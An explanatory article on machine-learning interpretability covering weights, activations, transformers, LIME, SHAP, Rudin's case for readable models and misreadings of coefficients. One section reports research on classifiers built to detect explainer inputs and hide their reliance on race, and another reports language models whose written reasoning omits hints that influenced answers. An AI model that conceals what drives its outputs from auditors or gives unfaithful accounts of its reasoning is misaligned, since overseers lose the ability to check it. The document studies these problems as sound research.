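# Showing a model's internals: weights, activations and learned structure as explanations

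## What is inside a trained model and what can be shown of it

A machine-learning model is a calculation that turns an input, such as a patient's measurements or a piece of text, into an output, such as a risk score or the next word. People choose the general form of the calculation, but the numbers in it come from training, which automatically adjusts them until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Because no programmer picked those numbers, the people who built a model often cannot say why it produced a particular output. Interpretability is the field of research that tries to find out why a model produces the outputs it does.

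Some methods of explaining a model change its input and record what happens to the output. Others show a part of the model itself, such as a coefficient in a regression, a branch of a decision tree or the value of one unit in a neural network. These parts, the model's internals, are its weights, learned structure and activations, and explanations based on different kinds of internals answer different questions.

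### Weights, structure and activations

A model that predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and age might be the equation price = 20,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age. Area and age are the input variables. (Much of the literature calls them features, but neural network researchers also use that word for a pattern that a network has learned to represent.) A person chooses the form of the equation, and training sets the three numbers. In linear regression, this is usually done by least squares, which picks the values that minimize the sum of the squared errors on past sales.

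Each of the three numbers is a weight. *AI Model Weights*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, uses the word in the same way for large AI systems, where weights are numerical parameters that get their values from training on numerous examples and that determine the model's output. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls all such numbers parameters and divides them into weights and biases. In this narrower sense, the model multiplies a value by a weight and adds a bias, like the 20,000 above. In everyday use "weights" covers both, so the flat model has three. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from Meta, has 405 billion, and the largest models have many trillions.

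Learned structure is easiest to see in a decision tree, a model that puts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions (such as "is the building older than 30 years?") and gives a prediction at the end of each path. Training selects the variable and cut-off for each question and the order of the questions. In a neural network, designers choose the number of layers and units before training, but training determines which connections are strong, weak or close to zero.

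An activation is a number the model computes while producing its output for a particular input. After training, the weights and structure stay the same for every input, while the activations change with the input. A display of weights therefore describes the model in general but doesn't show what it computed in any one case. A display of activations does show this, but only for the inputs displayed.

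### A network small enough to read

A neural network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A common function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

A network with two hidden neurons can compute the distance between two numbers, x1 and x2. One neuron computes ReLU(x1 − x2), the other computes ReLU(x2 − x1), and the output is their sum. For x1 = 3 and x2 = 1, the activations are 2 and 0, so the output is 2. Swapping the inputs changes the activations to 0 and 2 but leaves the output the same. If the inputs are equal, both activations are 0, and so is the output.

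All its internals fit in a few lines. It has six weights. x1 and x2 enter the first neuron with weights 1 and −1 and the second with −1 and 1, and each neuron feeds the output with weight 1. The biases are zero. The structure is two neurons with opposite incoming weights, both connected to one output. The neurons' activations for the input (3, 1) are 2 and 0.

Those two activations alone show that the first neuron supplied the whole output for this pair of inputs, but not what the second neuron is for. The six weights determine the output for any pair of inputs, including pairs that never occurred in training.

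Even in a network this small, the size of a single weight or activation means little unless we know which other numbers the model combines it with. If we double the first neuron's incoming weights, to 2 and −2, and halve its outgoing weight, its activation for (3, 1) rises from 2 to 4, but the network's output stays the same for every input.

### The parts of a transformer

The large language models of 2026 combine the same ingredients in a particular arrangement called the transformer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most common English words are single tokens, but Jurafsky and Martin show a German title by Einstein whose 12 words break into 27 tokens.

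The model first converts each token to a vector, a list of numbers stored as a row in a table of weights. In the original transformer of 2017, this vector had 512 entries. The vector at each text position then passes through a stack of layers, 96 of them in the largest version of GPT-3. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this path through the layers as a residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added.

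Attention carries information from one position to another. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from the transformer chapter in Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, the vector at "it" needs material from the position of "chicken". An attention head, one of several that work in parallel in each layer, gets it there in steps:

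1. It computes a query vector for the current position and a key vector for the current and every earlier position.
2. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, and converts the scores into positive shares that sum to one.
3. It computes a value vector for each of those positions, adds these vectors up in proportion to the shares, and writes the result into the stream at the current position.

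The shares are activations, because the head computes them anew for each text, but papers confusingly call them "attention weights". The actual weights are the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values.

Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called a feedforward network), which works on one position at a time. Jurafsky and Martin give its formula as ReLU(xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂, where x is the vector from the stream, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. It has the same structure as the two-neuron network but is larger. In the original transformer, each MLP has 2,048 neurons that read from and write to a vector of 512 numbers, which takes about 2.1 million weights. Each neuron has one activation per text position, so a text of a thousand tokens produces about two million activations in the same MLP.

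In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe a neuron's incoming weights as a pattern detector and say that its activation sets how much of its outgoing weight vector is added to the residual stream. They also explain why individual neurons are more likely than single entries of the stream to have a meaning of their own, which is a reason to study them. The stream's axes could be rotated, and the surrounding matrices adjusted to match, without changing the model's outputs, so there is no particular reason to expect a single entry to mean anything. Neurons can't be rotated in this way because ReLU and similar functions act on each one separately. Many neurons are nevertheless polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

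At the end of the stack, another table of weights, the unembedding, turns the last vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. The stream is a sum and the unembedding only multiplies and adds, so a token's score splits into separate contributions from each attention head, each MLP and the original token vector, as Ferrando and colleagues point out (leaving aside a rescaling step before the unembedding). Much of the work on transformer internals depends on this split.

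### What interpretation methods return

The chapter *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, in an earlier edition of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning, sorts methods by the kind of result they give the reader.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary statistic | How much the model's error rises when one shuffles the values of an input variable |
| Plot | A curve of the average prediction as one input variable changes |
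| Model internals | Regression weights; the splits of a tree; pictures of what units in an image network detect |
| Data points | A similar case for which the model gives a different prediction; a typical member of a class |
| A simpler model | A small tree or linear equation that imitates the original, everywhere or (as in the method LIME) near one case |

*Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods* calls methods that return internals "by definition model-specific". A method that displays a regression's coefficients or a tree's splits can't be used on a model that lacks them. This matters when somebody replaces the model. As Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of the newer edition, a team that moves from linear regression to a rule-based classifier also has to change its means of interpretation. By contrast, the team could redraw a curve of average predictions for the new model and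 read it in the same way.

Schwalbe and Finzel (2021) call this property portability in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review of more than 50 earlier surveys. They recognise a middle grade between methods that need only a model's inputs and outputs and methods that need its internals. DeepRED, for instance, extracts decision rules from a network using the outputs of its layers, without depending on the full architecture.

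Regression weights belong to two of Molnar's classes at once. The 3,000 in the flat model is an internal because the model multiplies by it. It also fully summarises the effect of floor area on the prediction, since one more square metre adds 3,000 whatever the flat's size or age. In the two-neuron network, by contrast, no single weight summarises the effect of x1, because the effect depends on the starting values of x1 and x2. The weight from x1 to the first neuron is 1, but raising x1 by one raises the output by one only if x1 is at least as large as x2 to begin with. If x1 is smaller than x2 by at least one, the output falls by one.

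### Three senses of transparency

Calling a model "transparent" usually means more than that its internals can be printed. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished three meanings of transparency that researchers still use to sort models.

*Simulatability* means that a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in the whole model to reach the prediction in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but human capacity keeps the range fairly narrow. Molnar, in *Scope of Interpretability*, doubts that anyone can really picture a linear model with five input variables. For trees, Lipton distinguishes the size of the model from the length of one calculation, since a tree can have thousands of branches while each case passes through only a dozen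 questions. No family of models is inherently simulatable, because a regression with enough variables or a deep enough tree is harder to follow than a compact neural network.

*Decomposability* requires each input, weight and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. A decision tree can meet this standard with a question like "is diastolic blood pressure over 150?". A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs cannot meet it, however simple its equation. Lipton adds that the intuition may be fragile. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

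*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on unseen data, but Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks.

A model can be interpretable in one of these senses but not another, so Lipton rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent. But to match a deep network's accuracy, they often need elaborate hand-made input variables that make them lose decomposability, while the network works on raw data that people can at least recognise.

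Later authors have ranked the three properties. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, the two-neuron network is a counterexample. Anyone can run it in their head, and each neuron has a plain description (one computes how much x1 exceeds x2, the other the reverse). But it is not algorithmically transparent, because rescaling a neuron's weights gives endlessly many versions of the same function, so training has no unique solution to converge to. The ranking holds only if algorithmic transparency means something weaker. The term seems to have shifted in that direction. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies it to models whose mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny. Read literally, that would include any network whose weights are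 available.

### Who can look

Not everyone who wants to study a model has access to its weights. The model's developer has all of its internals, and usually also the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Without that data and those copies, it is hard to answer questions about how the model came to be.

The next group is people who download an open-weight model, one whose trained weights the developer has published. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the policy for such releases, puts the weights at the centre of the debate on openness because they let others reuse what the model has learned. Anyone with the hardware can run the model, record every activation and alter the weights to see what changes. The hardware requirement can be large, since Llama 3.1 405B fills about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight. Open-weight models made up over half of the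 commercially available foundation models (large general-purpose models) in April 2025, according to a count in the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models. Outside researchers can therefore study the internals of capable systems, though generally not of the most capable ones.

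A person who uses a model through a website or a programming interface sends text and gets text back. The weights and activations stay on the provider's servers, so the public learns about them only from the provider or from researchers to whom the provider gives access. On their own, users can study the model only through its inputs and outputs.

The same divide exists for very simple models. Lipton reports that the American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, a close relative of the flat-price equation, and gives interpretability as a reason. Anyone who has the coefficients can read them, but a borrower who receives only the score cannot.

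## How showing internals differs from post-hoc explanation

Explanations of a model differ in when they come in and in what they examine. Designers can build a model so that people can explain it, or someone can apply a method to a finished model, which is called "post-hoc" explanation. Both approaches can examine either the model's internals or only its inputs and outputs. People often contrast post-hoc explanation with showing internals, which confuses the timing of an explanation with what it examines.

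| | Looks at inputs and outputs only | Looks at internals |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the model | A guarantee that the predicted price never falls as floor area rises; training that prepares a language model for missing words | Regression coefficients; the splits of a short tree |
| Applied after training | LIME; Shapley values | The images that most activate a neuron; probes; sparse autoencoders |

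The top left cell has examples, even though *Methods Overview* splits only the post-hoc methods by what they look at. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes lightly constrained models whose output has to rise when a particular input variable rises. A buyer can use this guarantee without seeing the weights. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) provides a language-model example, Steerling-8B from the company Guide Labs, which was trained to restore randomly hidden tokens. A user can later hide one word of a text and measure how the output changes, and the model's training already included gaps like that.

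### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the behaviour of a complicated one near a single input. For a text classifier, it works like this:

1. It makes several thousand variants of the text by deleting words at random.
2. It runs the classifier on each variant and records the score.
3. It makes variants close to the original count for more, using the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ sets how fast the influence fades.
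4. It fits a linear equation to the scores, using only a handful of words, and reports the coefficients of those words.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) applied LIME, a post-hoc method, to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. This could not be seen from the accuracy figure. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

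LIME assumes that the model is close to linear near the input, and that the parts of the input LIME switches on and off can express the real reason for the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of image patches can explain that label, because the tone is a property of the whole picture. LIME also needs the model to respond sensibly to texts with many words removed, which the model may never have seen in training.

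### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. The players here are the input variables, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average one. Each variable gets the amount it adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the variables could become known:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

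M is the number of input variables, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out variable i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the variables in S are known.

The two-neuron network that computes the distance between x1 and x2 outputs 2 for the input (3, 1). Shapley values divide this output between the variables by averaging how much each one changes it when added first and when added second, with 0 standing in for an unknown value. If x1 comes first, the output goes from 0 to 3, and then x2 brings it down to 2. If x2 comes first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and then x1 brings it up to 2. So x1 changes the output by 3 or 1, which averages 2, and x2 changes it by -1 or 1, which averages 0. The values add up to the output, but x2 gets zero even though the output depends on it. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be zero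 for input variables that matter to a prediction, and non-zero for ones that don't.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned the idea into the widely used method SHAP. They proved that among explanations that give each variable a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties: the numbers sum to the prediction, a missing variable gets zero, and a variable's number never falls when the model changes so that the variable contributes more. Most models can't run with inputs missing, so Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the average output given the known values. Their method usually assumes that the input variables are independent and fills the gaps with values from other cases. The number of sets doubles with every extra variable, so their Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear equation to variants of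 the input, much as LIME does. It differs mainly in using a formula to weight the variants that makes the equation's coefficients Shapley values.

### Where the two approaches give the same answer

For a linear model with independent inputs, anyone who has the coefficients can work out the Shapley values by hand. Suppose the model is b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and only some of the variables are known. The expected output uses the actual values of those variables and the averages of the rest. When variable i becomes known, its actual value replaces its average, and the expected output changes by

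wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

This amount is the same whichever variables were known before, so averaging over the orders leaves it unchanged. It is the Shapley value.

In the flat model, price = 20,000 + 3,000 × area − 500 × age. If the average flat has 60 square metres and is 40 years old, the average prediction is 180,000. For a flat of 80 square metres that is 10 years old, the model predicts 255,000, which is 75,000 above the average. Area accounts for 3,000 × 20 = 60,000 of the difference and age for −500 × −30 = 15,000. A method that uses only the model's inputs and predictions can return exactly the same contributions as those calculated from the weights.

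If larger flats tend to be newer, area and age are not independent, so knowing the area also changes the expected age. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition, a variable with a coefficient of zero can then receive some of the credit because it correlates with one that the model uses.

### Two networks with the same outputs

If d = x1 − x2, the two-neuron network computes ReLU(d) + ReLU(−d). Another network has one neuron, ReLU(d), with an outgoing weight of 2, plus a direct connection that carries −d from the inputs to the output. It computes 2·ReLU(d) − d, which is 2d − d = d when d is zero or positive and 0 − d = −d when d is negative. Both networks therefore output the distance between x1 and x2 for every input.

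LIME, SHAP and every other model-agnostic method must give both networks the same explanation, apart from variation due to random sampling. But the networks differ internally. One has a neuron for each direction of the difference, while the other has a linear term that is correct only when x2 is larger and a neuron that corrects it otherwise.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argue that attribution methods should ignore internal differences between networks that compute the same function. They call this requirement "implementation invariance" and justify it on the grounds that an attribution is meant to share out credit among the inputs, and that training may arrive at one version of the network or another by accident. DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass credit backwards through the layers, failed this test on a pair of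 equivalent networks. Their own method, integrated gradients, passes it. It adds up the output's sensitivity to each input variable along a straight line from a neutral input to the actual one. In practice the software uses the weights to compute those sensitivities, but the result depends only on the function, so it doesn't explain the network's internals.

The difference between the networks matters when somebody wants to change the model, but not for questions about outputs, such as whether a loan applicant with a higher income would have been accepted. Deleting the neuron ReLU(d) changes the output for (3, 1) from 2 to 0 in the two-neuron network and from 2 to −2 in the one-neuron network. Further training also affects the networks differently. Suppose a small training step adjusts the weights to raise the output for (3, 1). In the two-neuron network, the output for (1, 3) does not change,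 because it comes from a neuron that is off for (3, 1). In the one-neuron network, the output for (1, 3) also changes, because the step alters the direct connection, which both inputs use.

### What it means for an explanation to be faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation gives the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps match too. The explanation "it takes the difference and drops the sign" is behaviourally faithful to both networks, while "it has one detector for each direction" matches the steps of only one.

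Even tests of whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour can give conflicting results. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare several, including two for explanations that highlight words. Sufficiency checks whether the model keeps its prediction when it sees only the highlighted words, and comprehensiveness checks whether the prediction weakens without them. If a film review contains both "excellent" and "superb", and either word alone is enough for a positive rating, highlighting only "excellent" passes the sufficiency test but fails the comprehensiveness test. Shanklin and colleagues show that such tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of test must depend on the explanation's purpose. The choice has legal weight in the United States, because a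 lender who turns down an application must state the principal reasons.

Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for an explanation. It must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input or an internal variable, and the model must have been trained to handle such changes. LIME and SHAP often fail the second condition because they run the model on artificial inputs.

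### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019 that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail or medical care, and use readable models instead. Her argument has several premises, some stronger than others.

The argument holds only if readable models are accurate enough. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while reading the models helped the team correct the data and improve the predictions further. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict re-arrest from more than 130 factors. A list of three rules about age,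 sex and previous offences does about as well on data from Broward County, Florida.

Later work mostly supports this premise for tabular data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) tested models that predict by weighting known cases by their similarity to the new one. On 55 datasets, their mean accuracy was within 0.12 percentage points of an opaque counterpart's, though a neural network still produces the representation in which they measure similarity. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues that noisy data allows many models to fit about equally well, and that a simple one is likely to be among them if simple models can closely approximate the complex ones. That condition doesn't always hold. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical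 tasks in which opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, though by a limited margin. Readable models also take more effort, as Rudin concedes. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found significantly longer training times for methods that explicitly search for sparse models.

Language is a harder case. Steerling-8B routes much of its prediction through a layer of named concepts, and its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. But the rest of the model is an ordinary transformer stack, and Madsen and colleagues don't claim that people can understand the whole model.

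Rudin argues that explanations of an opaque model "must be wrong". A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the model, so nobody would need the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. This argument works against explanations meant to replace the whole model, but an explanation of one decision can be exact and still much shorter than the model. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes a system that keeps a rule-based model secret and releases a rule for each positive decision. On three credit datasets, the released rules had a false positive rate of zero, while LIME explanations, used as rules, had rates of 3% to 20%. The system could give exact explanations because the hidden model was itself made of rules, so the result supports Rudin as well as her critics.

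Other critics accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but deny that this makes them useless. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites a study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions with highlighted images than with the opaque system alone. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can suggest scientific hypotheses for researchers to test. Both defences depend on someone being able to check the suggestion against other evidence, which a borrower who receives a letter of refusal usually can't do.

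The premise that holds up best is that an explanation can imitate a model's outputs while using different variables. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so the imitation could use race even if COMPAS never did. This is the problem of the two equivalent networks in a form that affects people's liberty. (It doesn't show that COMPAS is fair, only that ProPublica's method could not establish how it works.)

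Rudin also objects that explanations leave too much out. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced the output, can look almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Showing internals can leave out just as much, as showing the two activations of a small network does. Her practical objections are that judges can't combine an opaque score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime, and that people make typing errors in forms with 130 entries. These seem to be objections to secrecy and length. By Rudin's account, COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

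Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if a readable one performs as well. Her milder proposal would require sellers of opaque models to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Both proposals assume that people can tell which models are readable, though not that a readable model always exists. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) cites a warning from Jacovi and Goldberg that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that somebody has to verify.

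### Hiding what a model uses

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could deliberately defeat both methods. The artificial inputs these methods create look different from real data, so the researchers built classifiers that judged real cases entirely by race or gender but switched to a harmless variable when an input looked artificial. On the Florida data, LIME ranked a meaningless variable first in every test case. SHAP did somewhat better, but in 84% of cases it still did not rank race first.

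Researchers have since looked for defences. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the Florida experiment and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP detect the hidden bias much better. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) presents a different explainer that resists the models built to fool LIME and SHAP. That is encouraging, but a better test would be an attack designed for the new method, because attackers can tailor a model to a particular explainer. Slack and colleagues had already found that models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) also reports a proof that unfair models can pass as fair even when their predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model directly.

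These methods can also give misleading results for models that weren't designed to deceive. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves, for moderately rich classes of model, including neural networks. They recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs, which can work better than many complex methods and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

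Someone who could look inside one of Slack and colleagues' classifiers would see a detector and two branches. Finding the same trick in a large neural network would be much harder because the weights are not labeled.

### Methods that add an interpreter

Several methods for explaining neural networks are applied after training, as LIME is, but use the model's internals, as a display of coefficients does. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a label from activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and is rewarded during training when another network can rebuild the activation from the description. In each case, the user sees the output of an additional trained system, which can be wrong even when the activations are recorded perfectly.

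In the two-neuron network, for example, a probe could tell with perfect accuracy which input is larger by checking which neuron is active. But the network adds the activations together, so its output doesn't depend on which input is larger. Madsen and colleagues describe this as the gap between the presence of information and its use. They also worry that sparse autoencoders can produce different sets of features from the same model when training starts from different random numbers.

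*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) classifies a method as intrinsic if its readable parts lie on the path of computation, so that changing them changes the output. By this test, a regression coefficient is intrinsic and a probe is not. In Steerling-8B, the concepts are part of the calculation, and each one's contribution to a token's score is exact. But the concepts' names could be wrong or incomplete. For example, a unit named "sports" might also carry information about gender, even though its numerical contribution is correct.

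### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, a practice known as chain of thought. This reasoning is part of the model's output, though it reads like a view of the inside. The model produces each token of it in the same way as any other token, and the text doesn't show the activations and weights that led to that token.

The model's written reasoning goes back into it as input for later tokens, so it can affect the answer. How much it affects the answer varies, and *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) links this to the difficulty of the task. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers cut the reasoning short or put errors into it. The answer often stayed the same, so in those cases it did not depend on those steps. When the answer does change, the written steps are part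 of its cause, but they don't show how the model arrived at each step.

Models' explanations also leave out things that influenced their answers. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) reports a 2023 finding by Turpin and colleagues that reordering multiple-choice options could change a model's answer, while its reasoning gave a logical-sounding justification that didn't mention the order. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites another experiment, in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

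*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an account can omit a hint and still be true in what it includes, since any short explanation leaves some influences out. That is a fair point about what counts as unfaithful, but a reader of such an account still can't tell whether the hint decided the answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and Arcuschin (2026) examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that about 21.7% explicitly rely on it for interpretability, with methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

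## Coefficients, curves, trees and rules

People usually call a model readable if it is a linear or logistic regression, an additive model, a decision tree or a rule list. A display of one of these is faithful because it shows the calculation itself. Readers can still draw wrong conclusions, most often by mistaking a number in the model for a fact about the flats or patients it describes.

### Coefficients and odds

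A coefficient in linear regression is how much the prediction changes when its variable rises by one unit and the others stay the same. In the flat model, for example, the coefficient is 3,000 for area and −500 for age.

Logistic regression predicts a probability p, such as the risk that a patient dies. It adds up weighted inputs in the same way, but the total is the logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p):

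log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Raising x₁ by one adds w₁ to the logarithm of the odds, which multiplies the odds by e^w₁. A coefficient of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, since e^0.7 is about 2, and a coefficient of −0.7 roughly halves them.

Doubling the odds raises a 10% risk to 18%, a 50% risk to 67%, and a 90% risk to 95%. To turn a coefficient into a change in risk, the reader therefore needs to know the starting risk, which depends on all the other inputs. In *Methods Overview*, Molnar uses this extra step as an example of the blurry line between readable models and post-hoc explanation.

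### One curve per input variable

An additive model replaces each straight-line term with a curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

Training determines the shape of each curve. The display has one graph for each input variable, with the variable on the horizontal axis and its contribution to the log-odds on the vertical axis. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

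In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) trained a model of this kind on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom died, and had 46 input variables. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Suppose a patient's other contributions cancel out, leaving a log-odds of −2.2, or a risk of about 10%. Adding the age term gives a predicted risk of 8% for a 40-year-old and 14% for an 86-year-old.

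Each curve averages zero over the training data, so someone editing the model can delete a curve without shifting the predictions up or down overall.

Curves show details that a single coefficient can't. The age curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 might reflect retirement, which changes people's activity and health insurance. They suggest that the jump at 86 might come from doctors treating the very old differently, or might be an artefact. In slides for a later talk, Caruana (2022) warned that jumps at round numbers almost always have human, social or policy causes.

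The graphs can also cover ranges with no data. For 91% of the pneumonia patients, the records give a heart rate of 0, meaning that it was normal or that nobody measured it. No patient has a recorded rate between 40 and 120, yet the curve continues through that range. Caruana and colleagues recommend printing a histogram of the data with each curve so that readers can see which parts to ignore.

The model also includes terms that depend on two variables at once, added to improve accuracy. It has 10 of these, out of 1,035 possible pairs, and each is shown as a heat map. One combines age with cancer, because cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. With this term included, the age curve alone no longer shows the full effect of age.

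### Trees and rule lists

A small decision tree that predicts flat prices might first split flats by whether the floor area is over 70 square metres, and then split both groups by whether the building is older than 30 years, giving four endpoints, or leaves. If training minimizes squared error, each leaf predicts the average price of the training flats that ended up there. An 80-square-metre flat in a 10-year-old building follows the "yes" branch and then the "no" branch, and the tree predicts, say, 250,000.

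The path is a complete account of that prediction and shows what would change it. A smaller flat, or one in an older building, would reach a different leaf. But the prediction is the same from 71 square metres to 200, and it jumps between 69 and 71. Sellers of two nearly identical flats could get very different valuations because of a cut-off chosen in training to suit the average case.

The order of the questions in a tree need not reflect how much each variable affects the price. In this example, putting the question about age before the one about area gives a tree with the same four leaves and the same prediction for every flat.

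A rule list is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order, where the first rule that fits a case decides the prediction. A made-up list for pneumonia might be:

1. If the patient is over 85, predict high risk.
2. Otherwise, if the patient has asthma, predict low risk.
3. Otherwise, if the patient takes more than 30 breaths a minute, predict high risk.
4. Otherwise, predict low risk.

Someone who reads only the second rule will wrongly expect a low-risk prediction for a 90-year-old with asthma. The third rule never applies to people with asthma, however fast they breathe. Readers can inspect single rules even in a huge list, as *Methods Overview* points out, but the meaning of the fortieth rule depends on the 39 before it.

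Other models use unordered rules. *FlagGAM* (2026) describes one, RuleFit, which extracts rules from a large collection of trees and uses them as yes-or-no inputs to a linear model with few non-zero weights. Several rules can apply to the same person, and the model adds their weights.

### How a correct coefficient can mislead

The size of a coefficient depends on the units. In the flat model, the coefficient for area is six times as large in magnitude as the one for age. If we measure area in square feet and age in decades, the predictions stay the same, but the coefficients become about 279 and −5,000, so the one for age is now 18 times as large. The choice of units can also hide a strong effect in logistic regression, where a coefficient of 0.07 per year looks negligible but doubles the odds every ten years.

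A common remedy is to multiply each coefficient by the standard deviation of its variable, a measure of how much the variable typically varies. If the standard deviation is 20 square metres for area and 25 years for age, the results are 60,000 and −12,500. These numbers are comparable, but they depend partly on the sample. In a city where nearly all flats were built within the same few years, the result for age would be close to zero, even though the model still subtracts 500 per year.

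Correlated inputs cause a worse problem, because the data may not determine the weights. Suppose each flat's record contains two measurements of its area, x1 from the seller and x2 from a surveyor, and the two always agree. Then 3x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 both equal twice the area. Models with weights (3, −1), (1, 1) or any other pair that adds up to 2 therefore predict the same prices. Someone who reads the weights (3, −1) would conclude that a larger surveyed area makes a flat cheaper.

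The two models give different predictions only when the two measurements differ. If a seller reports 90 and the surveyor 80, the model with weights (3, −1) predicts 190 and the model with weights (1, 1) predicts 170. Some training methods add a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 10 for (3, −1) and 2 for (1, 1), so they choose (1, 1). The penalty makes the weights unique and usually more sensible, but the choice comes from the penalty, not from the data about flats. In practice, correlated variables are rarely identical, and the few cases in which they differ determine the weights, so a new sample can change the weights a lot.

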